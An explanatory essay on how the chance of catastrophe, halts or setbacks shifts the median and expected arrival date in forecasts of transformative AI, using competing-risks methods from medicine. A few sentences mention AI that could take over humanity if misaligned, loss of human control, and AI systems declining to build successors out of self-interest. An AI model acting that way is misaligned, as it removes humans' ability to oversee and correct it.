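# Long-tailed forecasts of transformative AI: how the chance of catastrophe or delay changes the expected arrival date

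## What the right tail of an arrival forecast is

Forecasts of artificial intelligence are usually probability distributions over the arrival date, which is when the world reaches a chosen milestone. The milestone might be a machine that can do any job a person can do remotely. The forecaster spreads 100% of the probability over the years in which the world might reach it, though some forecasters reserve part for the chance that it never does. Many of these forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation about as much as the industrial revolution did, though each forecaster defines the threshold differently.

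In most of the distributions, probability rises steeply to a peak within the next few years or decades, then declines gradually over a much longer range of later dates. That range, with "never" at its far end, is the right tail. Part of it represents the chance that transformative AI is harder to build than it looks. Another part may represent events that would halt development, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic, the loss of the factories that make advanced chips, or an international ban. A single curve does not show how much of the tail comes from each, and the difference affects what the forecast implies.

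### Reading a distribution over dates

Here is an invented forecast for some milestone, in ten-year blocks.

| Years from now | Probability of arrival | Cumulative probability | Hazard over the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10–20 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 20–30 | 12% | 82% | 40% |
| 30–40 | 6% | 88% | 33% |
| Later (taken as 100) | 12% | 100% | – |

The cumulative column gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of each block. Plotting it gives a curve that never falls. The hazard is the chance that the milestone arrives in a period, given that it has not arrived before the period begins. The hazard in the second block is 50%, because 60 points of probability are left when the block begins and 30 of them fall inside it. Forecasters more often state a hazard per year. A steady hazard of 5% a year compounds to about a 40% chance of arrival over ten years.

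Three numbers can summarize such a table. The mode, the most likely date, falls in the first decade. The median, the date with 50% on either side, is about 13 years from now, a third of the way through the second block. The mean is the sum of each date multiplied by its probability. If each block's date is its midpoint, the mean is about 24 years from now, and more than half of that comes from the last row alone (12% of 100 years).

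Moving that last 12% from 100 years away to 500 raises the mean to about 72 years but doesn't change the mode or the median. If it moves to "never", there is no finite mean, but the median is still 13 years. The tail weight, which is the total probability on late dates or never, is 12% in every case. The median depends only on how much probability lies beyond it, while the mean also depends on how far away that probability is.

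Real forecasts have the same shape. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, uses the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as an example. Kokotajlo forecasts the arrival of an AI that can match the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. His distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over short and long timelines comes from people quoting different parts of nearly the same distribution, and these numbers make that plausible.

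A right tail is heavy in the mathematical sense if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and a long tail need not be heavy. If the hazard is constant, the chance of still waiting falls exponentially. With a median wait of ten years, it halves every ten years and is down to about 0.1% after a century. The tail is heavy if the chance of still waiting after *t* years is instead 10/(10 + *t*). The median is again ten years, but the chance of still waiting is 9% after a century and 1% after a thousand years. The hazard is then 1/(10 + *t*), which falls from 10% a year at the start to 5% after ten years and below 1% after a hundred. The mean wait equals the area under the curve that shows the chance of still waiting. Up to year *T* that area is 10 ln(1 + *T*/10), which grows without limit, so the mean is infinite even though arrival is certain in the end. The tail is heavier still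 if a forecast includes "never", because the chance of still waiting then levels off above zero.

### Four reasons for a late date

A forecaster might put 10% on dates after 2100 for several reasons. One is a belief that the problem is hard, but that belief alone produces a late forecast without much of a tail. A forecaster who was sure that the work needed sixty more years would concentrate the probability in a narrow range around the 2080s.

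Long tails come more naturally from being unsure how hard the problem is. If the work might take ten years or a hundred, the forecaster has to cover both, and each year without success is evidence for the longer figure. The hazard therefore falls over time, which can produce a very long tail even without any chance of catastrophe.

Interruptions come from outside the technical problem. A war, for example, could stop researchers who were five years from success. Finally, the milestone may be impossible, even with peace and unlimited funding.

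All of these causes can produce the same curve, but different evidence changes the probability of each. A year of quick progress in AI should lower the probability that a forecaster puts on the problem being very hard or impossible. It should barely change their estimate of the yearly chance of a nuclear war, and it lowers the risk of interruption by war only because it leaves fewer years in which war could come first. The causes also interact, since a harder problem takes longer to solve and so leaves more time in which something could interrupt the work.

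An interruption can be a setback, after which work resumes and the world reaches the milestone late, or a halt, after which the world never reaches it. A setback moves probability to later dates, but the cumulative curve still climbs to 100%. The probability of a halt isn't assigned to any date, so if the last 12% in the invented forecast stood for a halt, the curve would level off at 88%.

Forecasts also differ in whether they count interruptions. An undisrupted forecast assumes that no catastrophe or deliberate halt intervenes, while an all-in forecast allows for the chance of either. One person can hold both without contradiction, and the all-in forecast can only be the later of the two. Confusion arises when a forecaster gives one and the reader takes it for the other.

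### Vinge's dates and Chalmers's defeaters

The proviso about catastrophe is absent from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway change he expected to follow. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He allowed that it might not happen at all, but for technical reasons. Roger Penrose and John Searle had argued against thinking machines on principle. Some researchers also conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which might have left the hardware of the day ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge did not include war or plague among the obstacles, and he mentioned human extinction only as a possible result of the singularity.

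He also gave a deliberate halt no chance. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government were in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage, both economic and military, that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Fourteen years later, Vinge (2007) included the proviso in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a talk. He warned readers who came across the notes out of context that he still regarded the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. That is an undisrupted forecast, and in the next line he said that many catastrophic scenarios were plausible. Stewart Brand wrote in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, his summary of the talk, that Vinge believed a singularity in the next few decades was "the most likely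 outcome". Vinge may have put it that way aloud, but leaving out "non-catastrophic" turns the undisrupted forecast into an all-in one.

The talk itself starts from technical failure. In what Vinge called the Age of Failed Dreams, nobody ever works out how to write the software. Large automation projects collapse, demand for better chips dries up because no one can exploit them, and hardware stops improving although no physical barrier stands in the way. By 2040 ageing nerds in old-folks' homes are asking where the singularity went. Three longer futures branch off from there:

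- *A Return to MADness* revives the nuclear stand-off of mutual assured destruction, which Vinge thought a very plausible killer of civilisation once environmental stress was added.
- *The Golden Age* has a peaceful fall in population and high living standards for thousands of years.
- *The Wheel of Time* consists of repeated disasters and recoveries.

He found the Wheel of Time, a run of setbacks any one of which might turn out to be a halt, much more plausible than the Golden Age. He admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep such cycles would go or how long they would last, except that the worst of them could probably kill everyone. The failure of the software comes first, and it keeps humanity in the dangerous period long enough for the disasters to happen.

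The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) includes the proviso in the premises of its argument. The first premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human "before long, absent defeaters", where "before long" means within centuries. The later premises are that AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow, again absent defeaters, and then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

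A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers sorted defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters or a shortage of resources like energy. Motivational defeaters arise when people lose interest in building such systems or actively stop one another from building them. His examples include both halts and setbacks, though he did not name the distinction. A nuclear war "might set back our technological capacity enormously", while a global war or a nanotechnological accident might stop technological progress entirely.

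Chalmers defined defeaters narrowly. If a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion that a singularity will happen unless there are defeaters would be close to trivial. He therefore classed the technical ways to fail separately, as structural obstacles. Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, humans may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each improvement may lead to a smaller one. The border is blurry in places, and he conceded that resource limits could go on either side. But forecasters need this distinction between failing to solve the problem and being stopped from working on it.

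Vinge in 1993 and Chalmers in 2010 disagree about how likely people are to stop the work on purpose. Vinge all but ruled it out. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters. He also doubted that active prevention could last indefinitely, and if it didn't, it would be a setback rather than a defeater. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, their consensus matched Vinge's view that the US government would not block such research, because it would fear that a foreign power would get there first.

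Chalmers held that considerations internal to AI cannot settle how likely defeaters are. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that humanity may well destroy itself beforehand through disease, environmental damage or weapons, Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was content with the limited conclusion. That is a fair answer for a philosopher defending a conditional, but an all-in forecast also needs probabilities for the defeaters, which models like The Uncertain Future are meant to supply. Chalmers's own dates show how easy it is to confuse conditional and all-in forecasts. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and his credence in its arriving before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half". Neither statement repeats the proviso about defeaters. Taken literally, both are all-in forecasts, but they appear in an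 argument that sets defeaters aside, so a reader can only guess which kind he meant.

### Which milestone the tail belongs to

An arrival forecast means little until the forecaster specifies the milestone, and the most popular term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), no longer identifies a date. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists.

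Others had argued more fully for the same claim. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* that February, argued that existing language models qualify as general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, the comment sets out tiers of evidence. Current models meet the Turing-test tier and the expert tier, which includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, but the comment does not require it for general intelligence because few humans would meet it. George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found the field split. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, while Joscha Bach, a pioneer of the idea, says that today's systems need far too much data and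 computing power to qualify.

If the claim in *Nature* is right, AGI has already arrived, and the milestone Chalmers did not expect before 2040 has been reached. Forecasts of AGI's arrival then have no right tail, but forecasts of more demanding thresholds still do. Ord's threshold, in the Forethought essay, is the point at which AI could take over from humanity if its aims were misaligned with ours, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. Superintelligence is further off still.

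Moving the threshold also changes what can interrupt progress toward it. Chalmers allowed for defeaters at every stage, including some that can occur only between human-level AI and the more capable systems that follow. AI systems might cause a disaster that ends AI development. They might also decline to build successors, either because they were designed that way or because they see that successors are not in their interest.

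## How catastrophe and delay move the median and the expected date

A nuclear war that ended AI research for good would prevent transformative AI from ever arriving, but only if it came first. Medical statisticians call this structure competing risks. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, define a competing risk as an event that rules out the event of interest. For example, a patient who dies of cancer will never die of heart disease.

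For example, heart-failure patients in Ontario hospitals had an estimated 36.8% chance of dying from cardiovascular causes within five years of admission. The usual calculation, which treats a patient who died of something else like one who dropped out of the study, gave 43.0%. The higher figure is an estimate of how many would die of cardiovascular causes if nothing else could kill them. *Cancer outcomes research* makes the same distinction between real-world and hypothetical-world probabilities, which also separates an all-in forecast from an undisrupted one. The hypothetical figure is too high for the real world even when cardiovascular deaths and other deaths are independent.

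The same arithmetic works for arrival dates. The examples below are this report's own calculations and use round numbers chosen for convenience, so they are not evidence about how likely a war or a ban is.

### A halt with a constant hazard

Let *a* be the hazard of transformative AI arriving and *c* the hazard of a halt, both constant. These are continuous rates, which differ slightly from yearly probabilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, adds up the hazard over time and converts a total of *H* to a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is a chance of about 11%. A hazard of 5% a year gives a 4.9% chance within the year.

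The two hazards also add to each other, so the chance that neither event has happened by year *t* is e^(−(*a*+*c*)*t*). For AI to arrive in year *t*, the world has to get that far with neither event, and AI then has to arrive. The probability per year is therefore *a* × e^(−(*a*+*c*)*t*). Adding this up from today to year *t* gives the chance that AI has arrived by then:

*F*(*t*) = *a*/(*a* + *c*) × (1 − e^(−(*a*+*c*)*t*))

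The fraction in front is the chance that AI ever arrives, and the bracket is the chance that either event has happened by year *t*. *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data* (Martinuka, von Cube and colleagues, 2023) applies this formula to 618 COVID-19 patients in Isfahan, for whom the competing events were death in hospital (40 patients) and discharge (578). It assumes constant hazards to make the problem easier to understand. If the hazards change over time, the same calculation works year by year, but it no longer reduces to a one-line formula.

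Take *a* = 5% a year. Without halts, the median is ln 2/0.05 = 13.9 years and the mean is 1/0.05 = 20 years. Now add a halt hazard of *c* = 0.5% a year. The fraction in front becomes 0.05/0.055, or 91%, so 9% of the probability goes to "never". Setting *F*(*t*) to one half and solving for *t* gives the median:

*t* = ln(2*a*/(*a* − *c*))/(*a* + *c*) = ln(0.1/0.045)/0.055 = 14.5 years

The mean becomes infinite, because 9% of the futures have no arrival date and so count as infinitely late. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* describes a model that uses the same convention for patients. A patient who has the competing event first counts as having an infinite time to the main event.

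A 9% chance that transformative AI never arrives moves the median by less than eight months, because most of that 9% comes from futures in which AI would have arrived late anyway. By year 13.9, the old median, halts have removed only 1.5 percentage points of arrivals, which leaves the cumulative probability of arrival at 48.5% instead of 50%. That probability is then rising by about 2.3 points a year, so it reaches 50% roughly eight months later.

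The median moves much further if progress is slow or the halt hazard is high.

| Arrival hazard per year | Halt hazard per year | Median without halts | Median with halts | Chance of never | Mean without halts | Mean if AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 2% | 5 years | 4.9 years |
| 5% | 0.5% | 13.9 | 14.5 | 9% | 20 | 18.2 |
| 5% | 2% | 13.9 | 17.2 | 29% | 20 | 14.3 |
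| 5% | 4% | 13.9 | 25.6 | 44% | 20 | 11.1 |
| 5% | 5% | 13.9 | none | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 69.3 | 92.4 | 33% | 100 | 66.7 |

With an annual halt hazard of 0.5%, someone who expects transformative AI within a few years can ignore halts when quoting a median. For someone whose median is 69 years away, the same hazard adds 23 years to the median and a one-in-three chance that transformative AI never arrives. So even if two people agree about the risk of war, the one with the longer timeline has far more reason to mention it.

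If *c* is at least as large as *a*, there is no median, because the cumulative probability that AI has arrived levels off at or below 50%. When *c* is just below *a*, the median is very sensitive to *c*. With *a* at 5%, raising *c* from 4% to 4.9% moves the median from 26 years to 47.

A forecaster can give transformative AI a lower chance of arriving by 2060 than a colleague does just because they think a catastrophe is more likely to come first. They don't have to expect slower research or a harder technical problem. Austin and colleagues found a similar effect in the Ontario data. Heart-failure patients who also had cancer were clearly less likely to die of heart disease, because cancer killed some of them first. Among patients who were still alive, the rate of cardiac death was about the same with or without cancer.

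### Why the average date falls among the futures where AI arrives

Across the futures in which no halt comes first, the average arrival date is 18.2 years away rather than 20.

*Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) recommends a way of simulating such data that makes the result easier to understand. The first step is to draw the time of the first event, using the sum of the hazards, here 5.5% a year. The second is to draw which event it was, with odds in proportion to the two hazards, here ten to one for AI. Because those odds are the same at every date, arrivals and halts both take 1/0.055 = 18.2 years on average.

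If AI would arrive in 10 years without interference, the probability that no halt comes first is 95%. That probability falls to 78% for an arrival due in 50 years and 61% for one due in a century. Halts therefore prevent a larger share of late arrivals than early ones, so the arrivals that still happen are earlier on average.

The conditional mean, which is the average arrival date assuming that AI arrives, can therefore mislead badly. Suppose a forecaster raises the halt hazard from 0.5% a year to 4% and reports only the conditional mean. The reported figure drops from 18 years to 11, so the forecaster seems to have moved to shorter timelines. But the median has risen from 14.5 years to 25.6, and the chance that AI never arrives has risen from 9% to 44%.

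This fall happens only if the risk accumulates over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from the existence of models at a given level of capability, and it accrues for every month the world stays at that level. Step hazard comes from each move to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows in advance. The paper is about an irreversible loss of human control over AI, not the kind of halt considered here, but the same distinction applies. The risk of nuclear war accrues every year, while the risk that an accident with a new model provokes a permanent ban may accrue with each new model. In that case, the time between models doesn't affect the total risk.

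If the whole 9% chance of never comes from steps of this kind, and reaching transformative AI takes the same number of steps at any speed, then early and late arrivals lose the same share of their probability and the conditional mean stays at 20 years. The median moves further than before, to 16.0 years instead of 14.5, because early arrivals now lose a larger share. The chance of never is 9% in both cases, so that figure alone doesn't determine how far the median moves.

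### Setbacks, and how weight differs from length

The next case replaces the halt with a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives 100 years later than it otherwise would. Early and late arrivals are equally likely to be delayed, and the arrival hazard stays at 5% a year.

A 10% chance of 100 extra years adds 10 years to the mean, raising it from 20 to 30. Only the 90% of futures without the delay can produce an arrival in the first hundred years, so the median is the time *t* at which 0.9 × (1 − e^(−0.05*t*)) equals one half. That is ln(2.25)/0.05 = 16.2 years, up from 13.9.

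If the delay lasts 1,000 years, the mean becomes 120 years, but the median is still 16.2. The median stays the same even if the delay lasts forever and becomes a halt. The change in the median depends on the probability of the setback, while the change in the mean depends on that probability multiplied by the length of the delay. The next table shows four setbacks that each add ten years to the mean.

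| Chance of delay | Length of delay | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| no delay | – | 13.9 years | 20 years |
| 100% | 10 years | 23.9 | 30 |
| 50% | 20 years | 26.3 | 30 |
| 10% | 100 years | 16.2 | 30 |
| 1% | 1,000 years | 14.1 | 30 |

If a delay would be longer than the median itself, and its probability *q* is the same for early and late arrivals, the new median is the date at which the undisrupted forecast reaches 50%/(1 − *q*). This holds for a forecast of any shape. For a 10% chance of delay, the threshold is 55.6%. In the invented forecast of ten-year blocks, with 40% in the first decade and 30% in the second, the median would move from 13 years to 15.

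The rule also shows when the median stops being robust. With the exponential forecast and a 100-year delay, the median is 36 years if the chance of delay is 40%, and 79 years if it is 49%. Once the chance passes one half, the median falls after the delay, and at 60% it is 104 years. A forecaster who is unsure whether the chance of a long delay is 40% or 60% therefore has no usable median.

The example gives an arrival due next year the same 10% chance of delay as one due in eighty years. That makes sense if the danger is concentrated in the next few months or attached to the steps themselves, but not if it could come in any year, as a war might. Suppose instead that setbacks occur at a rate of 0.5% a year while the work continues, and that each one stops the work for 100 years, after which it resumes where it left off. The researchers still need 20 years of working time on average. They suffer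 an average of 0.5/5 = 0.1 setbacks in that time, so the mean is 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 30 years, as before. The median, however, is 14.5 years, because during the first century a setback has the same effect as a halt, so the halt formula still applies.

An interruption moves the median only by taking probability away from dates before the median. If it mostly affects futures in which AI would have arrived late anyway, it can have a high probability, or move the mean centuries later, and barely change the median.

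The assumption that work resumes where it left off favors an earlier expected date. If a war also destroys knowledge, each setback delays arrival by more than 100 years, and the mean rises by more than 10 years.

### When fast progress and danger go together

The halt formula depends on both the arrival hazard and the halt hazard, and forecasters don't know either one. Uncertainty about the arrival hazard lengthens the tail of the forecast even when there is no risk of a halt. It also raises the question of whether futures with faster progress are more dangerous.

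Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the fast world, the hazard is 10% a year for AI's arrival and 2% a year for a halt. In the slow world, the hazards are 2% and 0.1%. The probability that AI arrives before a halt is 10/12, or 83%, in the fast world and 2/2.1, or 95%, in the slow one, so the overall probability is 89%.

If the halt hazards are swapped, so that the fast world is the safe one, AI comes first with probability 99% in that world but only 50% in the slow, dangerous one, and the overall chance drops to 75%. If the two hazards are independent, all four combinations are equally likely and the chance is 82%. Taken separately, the hazards have the same odds in all these cases: the arrival hazard is equally likely to be 10% or 2%, and the halt hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. Using the average hazards in the formula gives 85%, which is not the correct chance in any of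 these cases.

| Which world has the high halt hazard | Chance that AI comes first | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The fast one | 89% | 16.6 years |
| Independent of speed | 82% | 15.8 |
| The slow one | 75% | 15.1 |

Without any halts the median would be 14.1 years. Surprisingly, the case with the lowest chance of AI ever arriving has the earliest median. A high halt hazard lowers the chance of arrival most in the slow world, where it has decades to act, but most arrivals in that world would have come after the median anyway. In the fast world the same hazard prevents fewer arrivals in total, but a large share of them would have come in the early years that determine the median. Forecasters therefore need to worry about a high hazard in the slow world when estimating the chance of arrival, and in the fast world when estimating the median date.

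There are decent arguments for expecting catastrophe to be more likely if AI develops quickly, and for expecting the opposite. An arms race between great powers would speed up AI and make war more likely. On the other hand, stable and prosperous countries can pay for research and stay out of wars, while poverty and political breakdown slow research and bring new dangers.

More data of the usual kind would not show whether catastrophe and the arrival of transformative AI are independent. Medicine has the same problem. When a patient dies of a relapse, nobody can observe when the treatment would have killed them. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that analysts therefore cannot recover the distribution of either event on its own unless they assume that the two are independent, and no test can check that assumption. Austin and colleagues add that biology often suggests some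 dependence, sometimes strong, so independent competing risks may be relatively rare in medicine. AI forecasters also have far less data than doctors with thousands of patients, since there is only one history and neither transformative AI nor catastrophe has happened in it.

An undisrupted forecast of transformative AI is ambiguous unless it specifies how catastrophe is avoided. Studies of competing causes of death have a similar problem. According to *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, the usual calculation gives the chance of dying from one cause in a world without the others only if the causes are independent. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, a comment from 2026, argues that imagining a setting without the competing events is often impossible or scientifically uninformative, and that defining it properly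 means imagining an intervention that prevents them. In the case of AI, the great powers might avoid nuclear war by luck while staying as hostile as they are, or they might settle their differences, in which case they might also spend less on AI. "Assuming no catastrophe" covers both cases, and the arrival dates could be years apart.

Allignol and colleagues found that results are hardest to interpret when a treatment lowers both hazards at once. If it lowers the competing hazard by more, the event of interest can become more common even though its own hazard has fallen. A policy on AI could have the same effect. Suppose a treaty between the great powers cuts the arrival hazard from 5% to 4% a year and the halt hazard from 0.5% to 0.1%. The treaty would delay the median arrival from 14.5 years to 17.5, but it would also raise the chance that transformative AI ever arrives from 91% to 98%.

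### What can replace an infinite mean

*what do you mean by a two year agi timeline*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that most people who quote a timeline mean the median of their distribution. They can't mean the average, as the post's author had assumed, if they put any probability on "never", because the average is then infinite or undefined. The post suggests that they state the chance of never next to the median if that chance isn't negligible.

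The next table applies several other candidates to the undisrupted forecast with a 5% hazard, the 10% chance of a 100-year setback, and the halt hazard of 0.5% a year.

| Measure | Undisrupted | Setback | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 13.9 years | 16.2 years | 14.5 years |
| 90th percentile | 46 years | 101 years | 84 years |
| 95th percentile | 60 years | 115 years | none |
| Mean, counting later dates as 100 years | 19.9 years | 27.9 years | 25.6 years |
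| Mean, counting later dates as 1,000 years | 20 years | 30 years | 107 years |
| Mean if AI arrives | 20 years | 30 years | 18.2 years |
| Value of arrival, discounted at 3% a year | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

A quantile such as the median or the 90th percentile still exists when the event might never happen, provided the event's probability eventually reaches that level. Sparapani, Logan and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric competing risks analysis using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees (BART)*, define quantiles on the all-in curve, as the earliest time by which the event of interest has reached a given probability. Adding the halt hazard leaves the 10th percentile at about 2.1 years but moves the 90th from 46 years to 84, and since the curve levels off at 91%, there is no 95th percentile. A forecaster who publishes only a median and a 90th percentile hides whatever lies beyond the 90th.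 The missing 95th percentile shows that the chance of the event ever happening is below 95%, so it would be a mistake to drop it from a table because the software returned an error.

Medical statisticians also use a mean with a cut-off. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe it as the average survival up to a chosen time, which is the area under the survival curve to that point. In an arrival forecast with a cut-off of 100 years, every future in which AI has not arrived by then counts as 100 years. The resulting mean is finite and takes some account of the tail, but it depends mostly on the cut-off. With the halt hazard of 0.5%, the mean is 20 years for a cut-off of 50 years, 26 for a cut-off of 100 and 107 for a cut-off of 1,000. *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* therefore recommends fixing the cut-off in advance and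 for a clinical reason. AI forecasters have no obvious equivalent, though they might use the end of a career or of a policy's life.

It would also be a mistake to use the medical formula unchanged. With competing risks, that article measures the area under the curve for surviving every cause, so it counts time only until the first event of any kind. This is sensible for measuring how long patients live. Applied to AI, it would stop counting at the war, and the 100-year mean would be 18.1 years, lower than with no wars at all. The AI calculation has to keep counting time after a halt, up to the cut-off.

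The conditional mean avoids an infinite expected date by leaving out the futures in which transformative AI never arrives, but this can make a forecast look too early. In the table, it makes the forecast with a risk of permanent halt look like the earliest of the three. It is a reasonable estimate of when transformative AI will arrive if it does, provided that the probability of arrival is reported with it.

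A discounted value can include the cases where AI never arrives without needing a cut-off date. If arrival is worth 1 today and loses 3% of its value for each year of waiting, compounded continuously, then with constant hazards its expected value is *a*/(*a* + *c* + *r*), where *r* is the discount rate. Discounting therefore has the same effect as an additional halt hazard. A halt counts as zero, and after 100 years only 5% of the value is left, so a century's setback is nearly as bad as a halt. That may not matter to an investor, but for someone who cares about the long-run future of humanity, discounting removes most of the information they wanted. Without discounting, the measure is the chance that AI ever arrives. The measure also assumes that arrival is good, and anyone who expects it to go badly would count the delay as a gain.

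Many decisions don't require an average. In the Forethought essay, Ord considers whether to write another book, which would need about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. This calculation uses only the cumulative probability at one date, so the tail in 2150 doesn't affect it. The 80% slightly overstates the book's value, however, because it includes futures in which a catastrophe came before AI, and a book on AI policy would be of little use in those. At the illustrative hazards of 5% and 0.5%, they make up about 2% of all futures after five years.

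## Long tails that come from not knowing the rate of progress

With a halt hazard of 0.5% a year, the earlier forecast of transformative AI had a median of 14.5 years and a 90th percentile of 84. A forecaster who gives catastrophe no chance can arrive at the same median and 90th percentile if they think the arrival hazard is constant but unknown, and have a suitable probability distribution over its possible values. Their 10th percentile is 1.8 years instead of 2.1, and their 75th is 36 instead of 32. The percentiles that forecasters usually publish are too similar to tell the two forecasts apart. The difference is clear only much later. After 1,000 years, the chance that AI has not arrived is still 9% in the forecast with halts, but 0.2% in the forecast without them.

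### How an unknown hazard produces a power law

Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard of reaching the milestone is equally likely to be 20% or 1% a year, which averages to 10.5%. Ten years then pass without the milestone. The chance of that was 14% if the hazard is 20% and 90% if it is 1%, so the forecaster should now be 87% sure that it is 1%. Their average hazard has fallen to 3.5%, even though the true hazard has stayed the same.

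With only two candidates the decline stops at 1% a year, and from there the tail is exponential. It goes on for ever if the forecaster allows for hazards arbitrarily close to zero. A gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over positive numbers, does this conveniently. It has a shape α and a rate β, and the average hazard is α/β. Averaging e^(−λ*t*), the chance of still waiting at a known hazard λ, over the gamma distribution gives

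*S*(*t*) = (1 + *t*/β)^(−α)

This is a power law, so for long waits, doubling *t* divides the chance of still waiting by about 2^α. The hazard is α/(β + *t*), which falls every year.

The average wait at a known hazard is 1/λ, and the mean of the whole forecast is therefore the average of 1/λ. That comes to β/(α − 1) if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, the hazards near zero contribute so much that the mean is infinite. The curve 10/(10 + *t*), used earlier to illustrate a heavy tail, has α = 1 and β = 10. The forecast that imitated the halt has α of about 1.67, β of about 28 and a mean of 42 years. (Analysts of expert surveys fit gamma curves to the arrival dates themselves, which is a different use and gives a roughly exponential tail.)

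The next table compares five forecasts in which transformative AI is certain to arrive eventually and the median wait is ten years. In the lognormal forecasts, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

| Distribution | Mean | 90th percentile | Still waiting after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 14.4 years | 33 years | 0.1% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 16.5 | 36 | 1.1% |
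| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 31 | 68 | 6.2% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 24 | 52 | 3.8% |
| Power law, α = 1 | infinite | 90 | 9.1% |

For any date that a planner cares about, the lognormal with σ = 1.5 has a longer tail than the power law with α = 2. Mathematicians count any power law as heavier-tailed than any lognormal, but this power law overtakes the lognormal only after some 3,000 years.

An infinite mean like this also deserves some suspicion, because it depends on a guess about very small hazards. In the last row, 1% of the probability lies on hazards below 0.1% a year. Removing that 1% lowers the mean from infinity to 41 years but the median only from 10 years to 9.8. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a yearly chance of one in a thousand from one in a million.

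### Laplace's rule and Davidson's replacement

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecast the arrival of AGI assuming this kind of ignorance. The report, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field of AI, and who has to estimate when AGI will arrive. Each year they learn only how much effort is going into AI and whether AGI has arrived.

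Laplace's rule of succession is the classic way to estimate an unknown chance of success. Laplace used it to find the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. If all *n* trials so far have failed, the rule gives the next one a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If each year counts as one trial and there were 64 failures by 2020, the chance of AGI in the following year is 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

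Davidson thought that figure far too high because the rule's starting estimate is too optimistic. It gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Even 64 years of failure don't lower the estimate enough to correct this. The rule is also sensitive to the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

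His replacement keeps the trials and adds two inputs. The first-trial probability, 1/*N*, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how firmly the forecaster holds to that starting point. The name comes from treating the forecaster's initial opinion as a set of imaginary past trials, and Laplace's rule amounts to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next year is

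1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and *v* is 1, a hundred failures halve the yearly chance to 1/200. The same failures lower it only to 1/110 if *v* is 10, and cut it to 1/1100 if *v* is 0.1. Davidson thought the first change too small and the second too large, and preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. In the long run the forecast follows a power law, in which *v* plays the same role as α in the gamma calculation.

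His central case for yearly trials has a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364, so the chance of another failure is 363/364. The year after that, it is 364/365, and so on. When sixteen of these fractions are multiplied together, each denominator except the last cancels with the next numerator. This leaves 363/379, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4.2%.

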